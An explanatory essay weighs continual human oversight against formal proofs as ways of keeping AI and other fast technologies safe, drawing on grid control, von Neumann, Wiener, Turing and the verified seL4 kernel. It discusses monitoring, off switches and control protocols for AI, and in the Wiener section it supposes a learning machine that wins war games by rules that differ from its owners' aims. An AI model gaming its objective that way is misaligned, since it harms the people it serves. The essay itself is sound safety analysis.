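# Continual Judgment and Formal Guarantees in AI Safety

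## What do the two philosophies claim?

Continual judgment and formal guarantees are two views of what makes a dangerous technology safe enough to use. Continual judgment is the view that safety depends on repeated decisions by people and institutions who observe a technology, correct errors and revise their rules. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that, under stated assumptions, a system meets a specified requirement or violates it with at most a specified probability. Advocates of formal guarantees hold that a dangerous system should have one before anyone trusts it. The companies that build the largest AI models mostly rely on testing, releasing and correcting them. A smaller group of computer scientists argues that this will not be enough for the most dangerous systems, and that proof must replace part of this process.

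### An AI system on the electricity grid

Electricity grid operators must match supply to demand from moment to moment and keep voltage and frequency within narrow ranges. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) describes control rooms where people watch thousands of data points and make split-second decisions, helped by automatic systems that follow simple rules, such as starting backup power when the voltage drops. Suppose a company offers an AI system to do part of this work. The system would monitor the weather, demand and the state of every large battery in the region, and decide several times a second which batteries to charge or drain.

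Believers in continual judgment ask who is watching the system and how fast they can correct it. For a system that runs part of a power grid, they would ask whether an operator has a screen and an off switch, how much of the grid the system controls in its first month, and who decides whether it gets more. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, keeps people in this supervisory role. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents machine learning as decision support that gives human operators real-time recommendations so they can decide faster.

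People who want formal guarantees want an AI system's makers to prove things about it before they switch it on. Dalrymple, who led a programme on such proofs at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), gives two example requirements for an electricity grid: the voltage never drops below a set level, and the grid always has a set number of minutes of backup power. The AI system would need a proof that its actions meet both requirements.

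The grid controller with a proof attached is still a hypothetical example. ZERO Institute's *SAGEflex*, which describes an ARIA-funded Oxford project, claims that AI methods have failed to win over system operators because the methods lack safety guarantees. *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's page on the programme, still lists grid balancing as a possible use, but ARIA cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical systems of this sort and moved its main effort to cybersecurity.

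### Testing, oversight and proof

Testing means running a system on chosen cases and looking at what it does. AI models are usually tested through evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra held that tests can reveal bugs but can never show that none are left. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception, which Dijkstra knew about, for functions that accept only a finite set of inputs, because an engineer can try them all. Nobody can test every situation a power grid might face. Dalrymple imagines a grid controller that has passed tests in many kinds of weather and then meets a transformer overheating in an unexpected heatwave just as clouds cut the output of the solar farms.

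After testing, people continue to monitor the system in use, often with automated tools, and can override it, restrict it or shut it off.

A proof requires a specification, which is a precise statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. Testing can proceed without one, at least for a while. For a power grid, "keep the lights on" is too vague to be a specification, but "the backup reserve never falls below ten minutes" is precise enough because one can say whether it holds for any state of the grid. Formal verification means proving, by steps that a machine can check, that a program or design meets its specification.

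A toy controller shows how a proof differs from a test. Suppose the specification requires a reserve of at least ten minutes, and the controller may draw at most five minutes' worth per cycle, and only when at least fifteen remain. If a cycle begins with fifteen minutes or more, at least ten remain after the draw. If it begins with at least ten minutes but less than fifteen, the controller draws nothing and the reserve does not fall. Either way, the next cycle also begins with at least ten minutes, so the same reasoning applies to it. A reserve that starts at ten minutes or more therefore never falls below ten, over any number of cycles and under any pattern of demand. A thousand simulated days without a shortfall would show only that the controller met the specification on those days.

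But the argument assumed that the battery does not lose charge on its own, that the meter reads correctly and that nothing else draws on the reserve. If the battery leaks on a freezing night, the reserve can fall to eight minutes without invalidating the proof, which applies only to a battery that does not leak.

This holds for every proof about a real machine, as people who promote proofs acknowledge. Nora Ammann, who now directs the ARIA programme, writes in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that a proof is only as strong as its specification and the assumptions beneath it. The best-known verified program is probably seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core software that controls a computer's hardware. Its developers claim that verification can show that seL4 is free of bugs, whereas testing could only find some of them. They also state in *What the Proofs Assume*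 that faults may remain in a few unverified low-level parts, such as the boot code and the handling of the processor's cache, where they rely on careful human review.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give a simple formula for how much a doubtful assumption costs. A proof about an AI system's effects needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and suppose someone has proved that the controller meets its specification for n steps according to that model. Then the controller will meet it in the real world with probability at least

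(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the controller acts once a second and ε is one in a million, this gives about 92 percent for a day and about 55 percent for a week. The true figures could be much better, since many errors in a model do no harm, but the proof guarantees only these.

Judgment depends on feedback much as proof depends on assumptions. An operator can correct only what shows up on the screen, and only while there is still time. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how little time there can be. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, does not list AI among the causes, so the case concerns grids and the people who run them. Earlier that day, operators had damped a series of oscillations on the network. The steps they took raised the voltage, though it stayed within its permitted range. The first major group of generators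 disconnected at 12:32:57, and within 24 seconds Spain had lost its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco. Spanish operators could lower the voltage with large coils called shunt reactors, but they had to switch them by hand. About 58 percent of that capacity was in service at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

### Where the views part

The two philosophies differ on when to decide whether a system is safe. On the guarantee view, a system must be shown to be safe before it goes into service. In the scheme Dalrymple describes, a separate program must accept the proof before the AI application may act on the grid. On the judgment view, switching the system on is one decision in a long series, and a fairly minor one if the system starts small. The system might advise the control room for six months, then run the batteries of one town, then those of a county, and the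 company could scale back or stop at any stage. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* endorses this approach for AI models, favoring learning from "iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". OpenAI also tests its models before release, but it treats those tests as a condition for closely monitored use and continues to assess the models' safety afterward.

The two philosophies also disagree about what confidence in an AI system's safety should rest on. On the guarantee view, it should rest on a proof certificate, which is a record of a proof that a small, trusted program can check without finding the proof itself. Finding a proof about a neural network that controls a power grid may be extremely hard, and the proof may come from another AI system that nobody understands, but a faulty proof fails the check whoever wrote it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that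 a few hundred lines of code can be enough for a checker. A regulator could then accept the result without trusting the company or understanding how its AI works. The regulator would still have to trust the checker, the specification and the assumptions. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 statement of the programme's aims, Ammann says people will need to audit the specifications and assumptions most carefully.

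On the judgment view, confidence in a system comes from a record of observation and correction. Part of that record is statistical. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. (For 95 percent confidence, the figure is about three failures per million miles.) This inference holds only while road conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. The rest of the record is evidence about the overseers. If a controller has four faults in a year and its control room catches each within an hour, those faults give evidence of how well the control room responds, which a year without faults would not.

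Designers who take the guarantee view try to leave as few unforeseen situations as possible. For instance, instead of predicting demand on a grid, they can require the proof to hold for every level of demand the lines could physically carry. For situations the world model still doesn't cover, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend runtime monitoring, which means checking a system while it operates and intervening when it leaves its expected conditions. On a grid, the intervention could not be a simple shutdown, so a trustworthy backup controller would have to take over and bring the system to a safe state.

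People who favour continual judgment expect surprises and try to find them early, while they do little harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour, so a developer must combine testing with monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. OpenAI had let its staff use a model built for long tasks, but paused access after finding failures that its tests had missed. It then turned the failures into new tests and restored limited access under closer monitoring.

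The Spanish blackout was unexpected and costly. Automatic defence plans, which cut off customers to save the rest of the network, activated in Spain and Portugal but could not stop a collapse caused by excess voltage. Like formal proofs, those plans depended on someone having anticipated the right kind of problem. So does Dalrymple's sample requirement, which sets a minimum voltage but no maximum, though a real specification would surely include both. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes a ten-month investigation by a panel of 49 experts, which recommended equipment and practices that are already available. The recommendations came too late for this blackout but may well prevent the next one of its kind.

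### Each view at its strongest

Advocates of continual judgment argue that nobody can write down in advance everything that matters about a new technology, partly because the technology changes the world it enters. They say people can instead keep each step small enough to survive, examine what happened closely, and keep the power to reverse it. Because some rules will turn out to be wrong, they think an institution that notices and repairs bad rules matters more than any one rule. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann concluded that what safety there is lies in "an intelligent exercise of day-to-day judgment".

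The case for formal guarantees starts from mistakes that allow no second attempt and machines that act before anyone can intervene. In these situations, evidence of safety must exist beforehand and cover cases no one has tried, which a proof can do but a test record cannot. Every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, including watching and correcting, but people who construct a proof must at least write theirs down, where outsiders can challenge them. Ammann adds that if the proofs can be had, people could let AI work in places where a human must now approve every step, and it could work faster and across larger systems than any human team.

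### Mixtures

Hardly anyone proposes either view in pure form. Dalrymple and colleagues want a portfolio that runs from cheap tests to full proofs, and ideally they would let collective deliberation settle how much risk a specification should allow. They also suggest guarantees that expire, so that a system has to pass verification again after a fixed period or go into a safe mode. On the other side, OpenAI mentions formal verification as a safety measure that has been impractical at scale but that future AI might make usable.

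AI companies also make if-then commitments, which look like guarantees but work differently. A company promises in advance that it will either have specified safeguards in place or stop work if a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. These commitments are a main part of responsible scaling policies, the published documents in which developers match safeguards to severe risks.

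A grid company could similarly promise that once its AI system controls more than 500 megawatts, expansion will stop unless an independent backup controller is ready. This rule resembles a specification in that it is fixed in advance, but someone still has to decide whether batteries that the system only advises on count towards the 500 megawatts, and whether a backup controller that passed its trials in mild weather is "ready". Thresholds for AI models are harder to measure than megawatts, because a dangerous ability shows up only in tests that people choose and interpret. The rule can also change. OpenAI says it deliberately made its own framework open to revision so that it would not lock in outdated safety methods.

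## What did von Neumann, Wiener and their contemporaries say about controlling fast technology?

Von Neumann's remark about day-to-day judgment, which people now quote in arguments about AI, comes near the end of an essay on nuclear weapons, weather control and world politics. *Fortune* published the essay in 1955, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*. By then von Neumann had helped to invent the modern computer and game theory, and he was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission.

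### Von Neumann's argument

Von Neumann began by arguing that the industrial revolution kept supplying more energy, better controls and faster communications, which let people carry out large operations faster. But human reaction times and habits set the pace of most activities, so people mostly used the extra speed to do bigger things in the same time rather than to finish the same work sooner. Armies, markets and states spread over more territory, and this expansion absorbed the tensions that new technology created for as long as there was territory left.

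By the 1950s, von Neumann thought, technology had run out of room to expand because it now affected the whole earth. The problem appeared first in war. By 1940, even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to fight as independent military units, and only Russia could take a major defeat without collapsing. With nuclear weapons, a minor invention might decide a war before the other side could develop a countermeasure.

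Von Neumann expected the crowding to get worse. He thought governments might soon change the climate, for example by spreading a thin layer of coloured matter over the ice fields, at about the cost of building a railway system. A change that improved one country's weather could ruin another country. He also thought energy might be free within a few decades. Neither forecast came true.

Von Neumann spent much of the essay explaining why he thought a ban on dangerous technologies would fail. Useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate. Reactors and bombs rely on the same physics, and whoever learns to calm a hurricane will also learn something about climatic warfare. Governments had worked hard to separate secret military science from open science, and their successes lasted perhaps five years. A ban would have to last much longer, and it would have to hold everywhere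 because a country that broke it would gain an advantage over those that kept it. Only a world authority could enforce such a ban, and nations would not accept an authority that strong unless they had already settled the quarrels that made it necessary.

Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war, but he noted that the revulsion against it after 1914–18 had not survived a serious political crisis twenty years later. He thought the remaining option was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", and that any attempt to find "automatically safe channels" for progress must end in frustration.

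An automatically safe channel, in this sense, is an arrangement people make once and then leave alone. For example, if someone could sort all research into safe and unsafe subjects and permanently forbid the unsafe ones, progress could continue without anyone having to think about its safety again. Von Neumann did not believe any such arrangement existed. He was not discussing whether engineers can verify a machine. He mentioned computers as another example of progress and was rather pleased with their reliability. Machines with up to 10,000 vacuum tubes performed many millions of actions a second and made only a few errors per day or week. At ten million actions a second, three errors a day would be about one error in 300 billion actions.

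The argument works by elimination, so it depends on von Neumann having considered every alternative. He gave real reasons against banning whole fields of technology, but he did not consider treaties that cover a single substance, licensing, or engineering standards. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, nearly every country phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, without a world government to force them. That was an easier case than nuclear weapons, since industry found substitutes and no army depended on the chemicals. Von Neumann claimed more than this, but he established only that a worldwide ban is very hard to keep when cheating brings a large military or commercial advantage.

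He also gave no reason to expect the small decisions to be correct. Suppose each one carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal mistake. The chance of surviving a thousand decisions is then about 37 percent. Confidence in a proof falls in the same way when its world model may be wrong at every step. A long sequence of decisions is safe only if people can correct most of their mistakes, and a nuclear war would be very hard to correct. Von Neumann took comfort in humanity having survived similar tests before, but any species able to look back on such tests must have survived them.

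### An authority for uranium

Nine years earlier, American officials and scientists had tried to design the kind of world authority that von Neumann thought unattainable. Their plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. Dean Acheson chaired the State Department committee that commissioned it. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the board that wrote it, and Robert Oppenheimer was the board's most influential physicist.

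The board concluded that inspection alone could not enforce the simplest plan, a promise by every nation not to make bombs. Uranium goes through much the same mines and plants whether it will end up in a power station or a bomb, so an inspector in a national plant would have to judge what its owners intended. And scientists good enough to spot a new trick would probably not want a career policing other people's laboratories.

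The board proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would do the dangerous work itself. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that produce bomb material and conduct research on explosives, so that its staff would know as much as anyone trying to cheat. Nations could do the less dangerous work under licence. If an inspector found a national government running a plant to separate uranium, that alone would be a violation, whatever the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants over many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would be alerted and would have plants on theirs.

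So the plan replaced a question about intentions with one about facts, much as a good specification does. It still needed judgment, since the authority would have to keep reconsidering which activities counted as dangerous. It also depended on the assumption that the authority could "denature" nuclear fuel by mixing in other isotopes so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it. That was too optimistic for plutonium. The US government later disclosed that in 1962 it had exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium, which has a high share of unwanted isotopes.

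The plan failed for political reasons before anyone could test the physics behind it. Bernard Baruch presented an altered version to the United Nations in June 1946, with punishments that no country could veto. The Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, wanted a ban on the existing American bombs first. Von Neumann could fairly have cited this failure to support his view of world authorities, but it was a single attempt at a bad time, and Baruch's changes had made the plan harder to accept.

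### Why small steps might work

The economist and political scientist Charles Lindblom supplied much of what is missing from von Neumann's case for small decisions. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he compared the textbook account of policy-making with what officials actually do. In the textbook account, an official ranks all the relevant values, lists every possible policy, predicts the consequences of each and picks the best. Lindblom argued that nobody can do this for a complicated problem. People disagree about values and often do not know how they would rank their own until they face a concrete choice, and no theory is good enough to predict the results of every option.

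Real officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose one, see what happens and choose again. Lindblom defended this as a better method than the textbook's. A small step resembles steps taken before, so experience is some guide to its effects. The official can check one prediction before making the next, and can usually undo a mistake fairly quickly. Other agencies and interest groups will protest if the official has overlooked something they care about.

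On this account, the decisions in von Neumann's long sequence don't have to be correct, as long as they are small and somebody notices when they are wrong. This is a much more plausible requirement, and I suspect it is what most defenders of continual judgment have in mind.

Lindblom admitted that the method can miss a good policy if no chain of small steps leads to it. The political scientist Yehezkel Dror raised a more serious objection in *Muddling Through: "Science" or Inertia?* (1964), arguing that small steps suffice only where present policies work tolerably well and where neither the problems nor the means of dealing with them change much. Von Neumann's premise was that they were changing faster than ever, which means he recommended incremental decisions for the conditions in which Lindblom's defence of them is weakest. A small change in a rule can also have large effects. For example,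 a one-line order could let a machine act without waiting for approval.

### Wiener on time

Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the common belief that a machine can do only what its makers put into it, so that they can always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers program that scored possible moves by weighting such things as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and from time to time adjusted the weights to match the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could beat the people who had written them.

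Wiener allowed that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But if the machine works much faster than they can follow, their criticism may arrive long after it could have made a difference.

He then explained why an off switch does not solve this. People rely on feedback to act, comparing what is happening with what they want and adjusting. A patient with ataxia can have sound muscles and still be unable to stand, because the muscles send back no information about the position of the body. Similarly, if an automatic factory makes as many bottles as possible and its owner learns six months late that nobody is buying them, he goes bankrupt even though he could have stopped the machines on any day in those six months.

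Where a machine acts so fast and so irrevocably that nobody has the information to intervene, Wiener concluded, its users "had better be quite sure" that they have given it the purpose they really want. He gave no formula, but the argument amounts to a comparison of two times. Let *h* be the time from the start of a fault to irreparable harm, and let *c* be the time people need to notice the fault, understand it and act. Continual judgment can prevent the harm only if

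c < h.

If *c* is greater than *h*, any protection for people has to be in place before the machine starts. Both times can be long, as in the factory, but for the Spanish grid operators who had to connect equipment by hand in 2025, *h* was only seconds.

This is the most useful rule to come out of the period, because it can be used to decide when each philosophy applies. The choice is also partly up to the designer. The factory owner could lengthen *h* by letting the machines make only a month's worth of bottles at a time, or shorten *c* by getting weekly sales figures. But someone has to estimate both times before the fault occurs, and nobody can do that for a fault they haven't thought of.

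Von Neumann's main example fares poorly under this rule. In his talk *Defense in Atomic War*, he warned that having a counter to each of an enemy's fifty possible tricks would not be enough. The defenders must be able to counter them "almost at the very instant they occur". That leaves no time for day-to-day judgment once an attack begins, although judgment may still prevent the attack.

Trial and error also wouldn't work for nuclear war. Wiener thought it quite likely that someone would use learning machines to decide when to launch missiles. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because enough wars to train it would probably kill everyone. It would have to train on war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules while destroying the country.

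Wiener's rule specifies when people need assurance in advance, but not how to get it. A proof would not have saved the bottle factory's owner, because the factory met its specification. Wiener compared such machines to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's horror story, which grants a couple's wish for £200 as compensation for their son's death at work.

Wiener argued in *God and Golem, Inc*, a book he finished in 1963, that the designers of a goal-seeking machine must foresee every step of the process, whereas people who act for themselves can look a little way ahead and look again when they get there. He thought fail-safe devices help against a danger someone has recognised, but hardly at all against one nobody has. He said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle that let him take over. For machine translation, he wanted to keep an expert linguist as critic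 because he did not believe anyone could soon write formal rules for what makes a translation good.

Slow processes can also be difficult to control because, as Wiener pointed out, two controllers work together badly whenever their time scales are far apart, whichever is faster. Fifty years of science are like a day in a person's life. A scientist who believes that the work serves human ends should keep re-examining that belief, but will see only a small part of the results. Here *c* may nominally be less than *h*, but nobody lives long enough to see the results and make the correction. An institution might, if it keeps records and its members are willing to reverse what their predecessors did.

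### Proof before the machine runs

During these arguments, a few people were working out how to be sure in advance that a machine would work correctly. On 24 June 1949, at a conference in Cambridge to inaugurate the EDSAC computer, Alan Turing presented *Checking a large routine* (1949), which showed how one person could prove that another's program was correct.

Leroy's lecture *How can we reason about software?* (2021), which reproduces most of Turing's paper, recounts how Turing compared checking a program to checking a long addition. If the sheet shows only the final total, the checker has to redo the whole sum at one sitting because of the carries. If it also shows the total of each column, the checker can verify the columns one at a time and in any order. Turing wanted programmers to help the checker in the same way, with assertions about what the machine's memory contains at chosen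 points in the program. The checker would confirm that each assertion follows from the one before, and that the last is the result the programmer promised.

His example computes factorials (4! = 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24) on a machine that can only add. To get from 3! = 6 to 4!, it keeps a copy of the 6 and adds it three times, which gives 12, 18 and then 24. The main assertion is that whenever the program returns to the top of its outer loop with a counter at *r*, the running total is *r*!. This holds at the start, when both are 1. If it holds at *r*, then adding *r*! to the total *r* more times gives (*r* + 1) × *r*!, which is (*r* + 1)!, so it also holds at *r* + 1. When *r* reaches the requested number *n*, the total must be *n*!.

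That leaves the possibility that the program never stops. Turing asked the programmer for a quantity that gets smaller at every step and cannot fall for ever. For the factorial routine he suggested

2⁸⁰(n − r) + 2⁴⁰(r − s) + k,

where *s* counts the additions in the inner loop and *k* marks the machine's place in the flow chart. The big multipliers ensure that finishing one round of the outer loop lowers the total even though the inner counter starts again.

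Turing's method already separates finding a proof from checking it, the feature that makes proof attractive to a regulator. It also has the usual weakness of proving something about an idealized machine, in this case one that can store numbers of any size. Turing remarked in passing that the answer must be less than 2⁴⁰ and that he had ignored this condition. 14! is about 87 billion, but 15! is about 1.3 trillion, which is more than 2⁴⁰, so the routine first fails at *n* = 15. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* redoes the proof in Why3, a modern verification tool, and also treats whole numbers as unlimited.

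### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

A proof about a program assumes that the hardware runs the program correctly. Vacuum tubes often failed, and in January 1952 von Neumann gave five lectures at the California Institute of Technology on how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes malfunction. In the published version, *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) treats error as a normal part of a machine's operation and analyzes how much of it a design can tolerate.

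Running three copies of a machine and taking a majority vote still leaves a weak point, because the device that counts the votes is made of the same unreliable parts. Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, described this as a case of "Who will watch the watchman", since each vote would need another to check it.

Von Neumann calculated when voting helps anyway. Suppose each of the three inputs is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the voting device fails with probability ε. The output is then wrong with probability

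η′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If the device fails 1 percent of the time and the inputs are wrong 5 percent of the time, the output is wrong about 1.7 percent of the time. Repeated votes bring this down to just over 1 percent, but no lower. If the device fails one sixth of the time or more, each round of voting brings the error rate closer to one half, which is the same as random guessing.

The one-sixth limit applies to the voting step under ideal conditions. A whole machine must also compute between votes, so its parts must be much more reliable. In von Neumann's first complete design, which triplicates everything at every step, each part must fail less than 0.73 percent of the time. A calculation 160 steps deep would also need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ parts, far too many to build. His second design replaces each wire with a large bundle of wires and reads the bundle as "yes" if at least 93 percent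 of them carry a signal and as "no" if at most 7 percent do. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. If the parts fail less than about 1.07 percent of the time, larger bundles can make errors as rare as the designer likes.

Even so, if each part failed once in 200 operations, a computer with 2,500 tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run eight hours between errors. Von Neumann called the technique impractical for the technology of the day. He had hoped it might explain how brains work. Warren McCulloch, who had helped inspire the research, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than he could expect to find in a real brain.

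This is a fully formal guarantee about a machine that never stops correcting itself. Gács (1986), working later on the same problem, observed that information stored anywhere in such a machine decays, so the machine must actively maintain it. Continual correction is compatible with proof here because von Neumann knew in advance what kind of error to expect and could build the response into the wiring.

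The construction depends on strong assumptions. Von Neumann took each part's failure rate to be constant, whatever its inputs and history, which he called "an unrealistic assumption." He also needed failures to be independent. Three copies of a program with the same design mistake will agree on the wrong answer, and the vote will return it. If the mistake shows up in one case in a thousand, even a million copies will be wrong that often. The construction also starts from a network that would compute the right function if its parts were perfect, so it can't correct a wrong choice of function.

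### How far the 1955 argument reaches

Von Neumann had proved a guarantee three years before the essay, so he is unlikely to have thought guarantees impossible. His pessimism is consistent with that proof because the essay is about progress, an open-ended process in which people who answer to rival governments keep inventing things that nobody has yet described. Nobody could write a specification for that process, whereas Turing's routine has one task and uses five lines of memory. Von Neumann was pessimistic because of geography, international rivalry and the closeness of useful techniques to harmful ones, none of which affects whether the routine computes factorials.

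Most systems that people worry about lie somewhere in between. A controller for a town's batteries is close to Turing's end, because a list of voltages and reserves covers most of what could go wrong. An AI system that advises a government on anything it asks is close to the other end. A proof that its advice does no harm would need a world model that includes political and social change. In the essay, von Neumann held that nobody can predict such change from first principles and that most early guesses about it are wrong. He based this on experience and did not prove it, but anyone who wants to build the world model has to show that he was mistaken.

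His argument also applies to enforcing a requirement for proofs, which is a separate problem from the mathematics. A company can prove things about its own machine without anyone's permission, but a rule that nobody may run a dangerous system without a proof amounts to a worldwide ban on unproved ones. If unproved systems are cheaper or available sooner, countries and companies will be tempted to break the rule, as von Neumann predicted of bans in general. A proof certificate would make it easy for inspectors to check the systems that developers submit, but they would still have to find any that developers don't submit.

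## How did proof and adaptive management fare in engineering before modern AI?

Turing and von Neumann had each proved a small program correct by the end of the 1940s, and Robert Floyd generalized their method in 1967, as McCarthy recounts in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989). By the late 1970s, a few research groups were trying to verify whole operating systems, while other computer scientists told them it could not work.

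### The quarrel over program proof

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that program verifiers had misunderstood how mathematicians come to trust a proof. Published proofs are often wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, restate it, use it in their own work and run into no contradiction. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code and gets back 20,000 lines of proof, without "a spark of wit" on any page. They thought nobody would read such a proof, let alone restate or use it, so there would be no grounds to believe it.

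Two of their other objections do not depend on who reads proofs. The first is that somebody has to turn informal requirements into a formal specification, and no proof covers that step. The requirements can be complicated: the payroll of the French national railway needed more than 3,000 pay rates. The second is that real programs and their requirements change daily. A single altered line can wreck a system, and the three saw no reason to expect a proof to carry over to a program that differed by one line. They also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe that a program cannot fail remove the redundancy that would have contained a failure. The designers of Euclid, a language intended for verified programs, had already decided against special provisions for handling errors, because verified programs should not have any.

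Several readers replied in Communications of the ACM's *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Leslie Lamport compared a program that nobody has shown to be correct to a conjecture in mathematics. W. D. Maurer answered the objection about unreadable proofs by noting that nobody reads a compiler's machine code either. He argued that people learn to trust the compiler and could learn to trust a proof checker. He conceded that no one can prove what users want. He expected verified programs to go wrong by following their specifications too literally, for example by sending a cheque for $0.00 because the specification didn't rule it out. He offered to verify a two-page cheque-writing program for about $10,000, but admitted that this was not good value.

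De Millo and his co-authors answered that there was no objective evidence that proof worked as well as even casual testing, only the testimony of people who did proofs for a living. This was a fair complaint in 1979. Lamport accused them, in a later note on his Letter to the Editor, of contrasting sensible engineering with a view held only by the most naive supporters of verification, though he admitted there had been quite a few of them.

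*Program verification* (Fetzer, 1988) reopened the argument on different grounds. Fetzer, a philosopher, argued that people can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process, and no theorem can rule out a broken wire. In *Editorial Process Verification*, published in Communications of the ACM, ten researchers called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that nobody in the field promised certainty about hardware. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had done so. Hoare had indeed written that one could in principle work out all the consequences of running a program from its text by deduction alone, but hardly anyone still defended that claim.

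In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise explained that a proof of correctness is about a mathematical model of a machine, and that people go wrong when they forget that the model and the machine are different. The same gap exists in all applied mathematics, and engineers deal with it by finding out how well the model fits. Computers are a favourable case because people build them to behave like the model.

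Testing deals with the physical machine directly, but its results may not predict how a program will behave in untested conditions. A driver who has tried a car on a dry road can guess how it will handle in the rain. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) instead compares a computer program to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it. Fetzer did not show that the assumptions behind proofs fail often, and only experience with real verified systems could show whether they do.

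### A verified kernel

The best evidence comes from seL4, a verified operating-system kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009, *seL4*). Its developers, the Trustworthy Systems group, say the proof covers 7,500 of the C lines and is 200,000 lines long. That is roughly 27 lines of proof for each line of code it covers.

The team wrote three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification, which defines what each request to the kernel should do but not how; an executable specification, which adds the data structures and algorithms; and the C code. The proof shows that the C code does only what the executable specification allows, and that the executable specification does only what the abstract one allows. Much of what people prove about the short abstract specification therefore also holds for the C code.

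The team spent most of its effort on invariants, which are statements that hold before and after every operation, like the assertion at the top of Turing's loop. One invariant, simplified, is that every reference the kernel might follow points to an object of the right type. The team proved more than 150 of them. Adding one takes a lot of work because it requires proving that every kernel operation preserves it, including operations that seem unrelated to it.

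Writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took about 20, of which about nine went into reusable tools and libraries. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel of this kind would take eight person-years including its proof, twice the estimate for an ordinary kernel with no assurance. A program called Isabelle checked every step of the proof, so they did not need De Millo's community of readers. Isabelle can also export the proof to a smaller, independent checker.

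The project also produced some of the objective evidence that De Millo and his co-authors had asked for. Student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the verification uncovered another 144. Most were simple mistakes such as typos, but many of them could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. However, nobody gave a team of testers the same number of person-years, which a fair comparison would require.

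An earlier attempt to verify a kernel, at the University of California, Los Angeles, had finished only a fifth of its proofs after five person-years, and the simplifications it needed made the kernel about ten times slower. The seL4 team had much better tools and designed its kernel to make a proof feasible. The verified version runs on one processor, with interrupts mostly switched off. Device drivers run outside the kernel, as do the programs that decide how to allocate memory. The team therefore had to prove that the kernel carries out allocation decisions correctly, but not that the decisions are sensible.

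De Millo and his co-authors were partly right about change. One new request, which combined some existing ones, took a day to design and write and less than a week to verify. Another feature altered less than 5 percent of the code but took about a person-year to verify, or 17 percent of the original proof effort, because it broke invariants throughout the kernel. The verification effort depends on how many invariants a change breaks, and the number of altered lines is a poor guide to that. This is manageable for a kernel because its job stays much the same for years, but a payroll program would need a new proof whenever the unions signed a new agreement.

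A proof's assumptions can also be reduced over time. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler was correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues extended it to the machine code in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, so it no longer depends on the compiler. That still leaves plenty to test. Gerwin Klein told Paulson that the team tests the proof's assumptions, the kernel's speed, how it works with other software, and whether its interface is what people intended.

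### Where the remaining faults lay

A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, so a faulty compiler can make a correct program misbehave. CompCert, a compiler for C, comes with a proof that any translation it produces behaves as the original program should. Xavier Leroy led the work, and the first full version took about three person-years.

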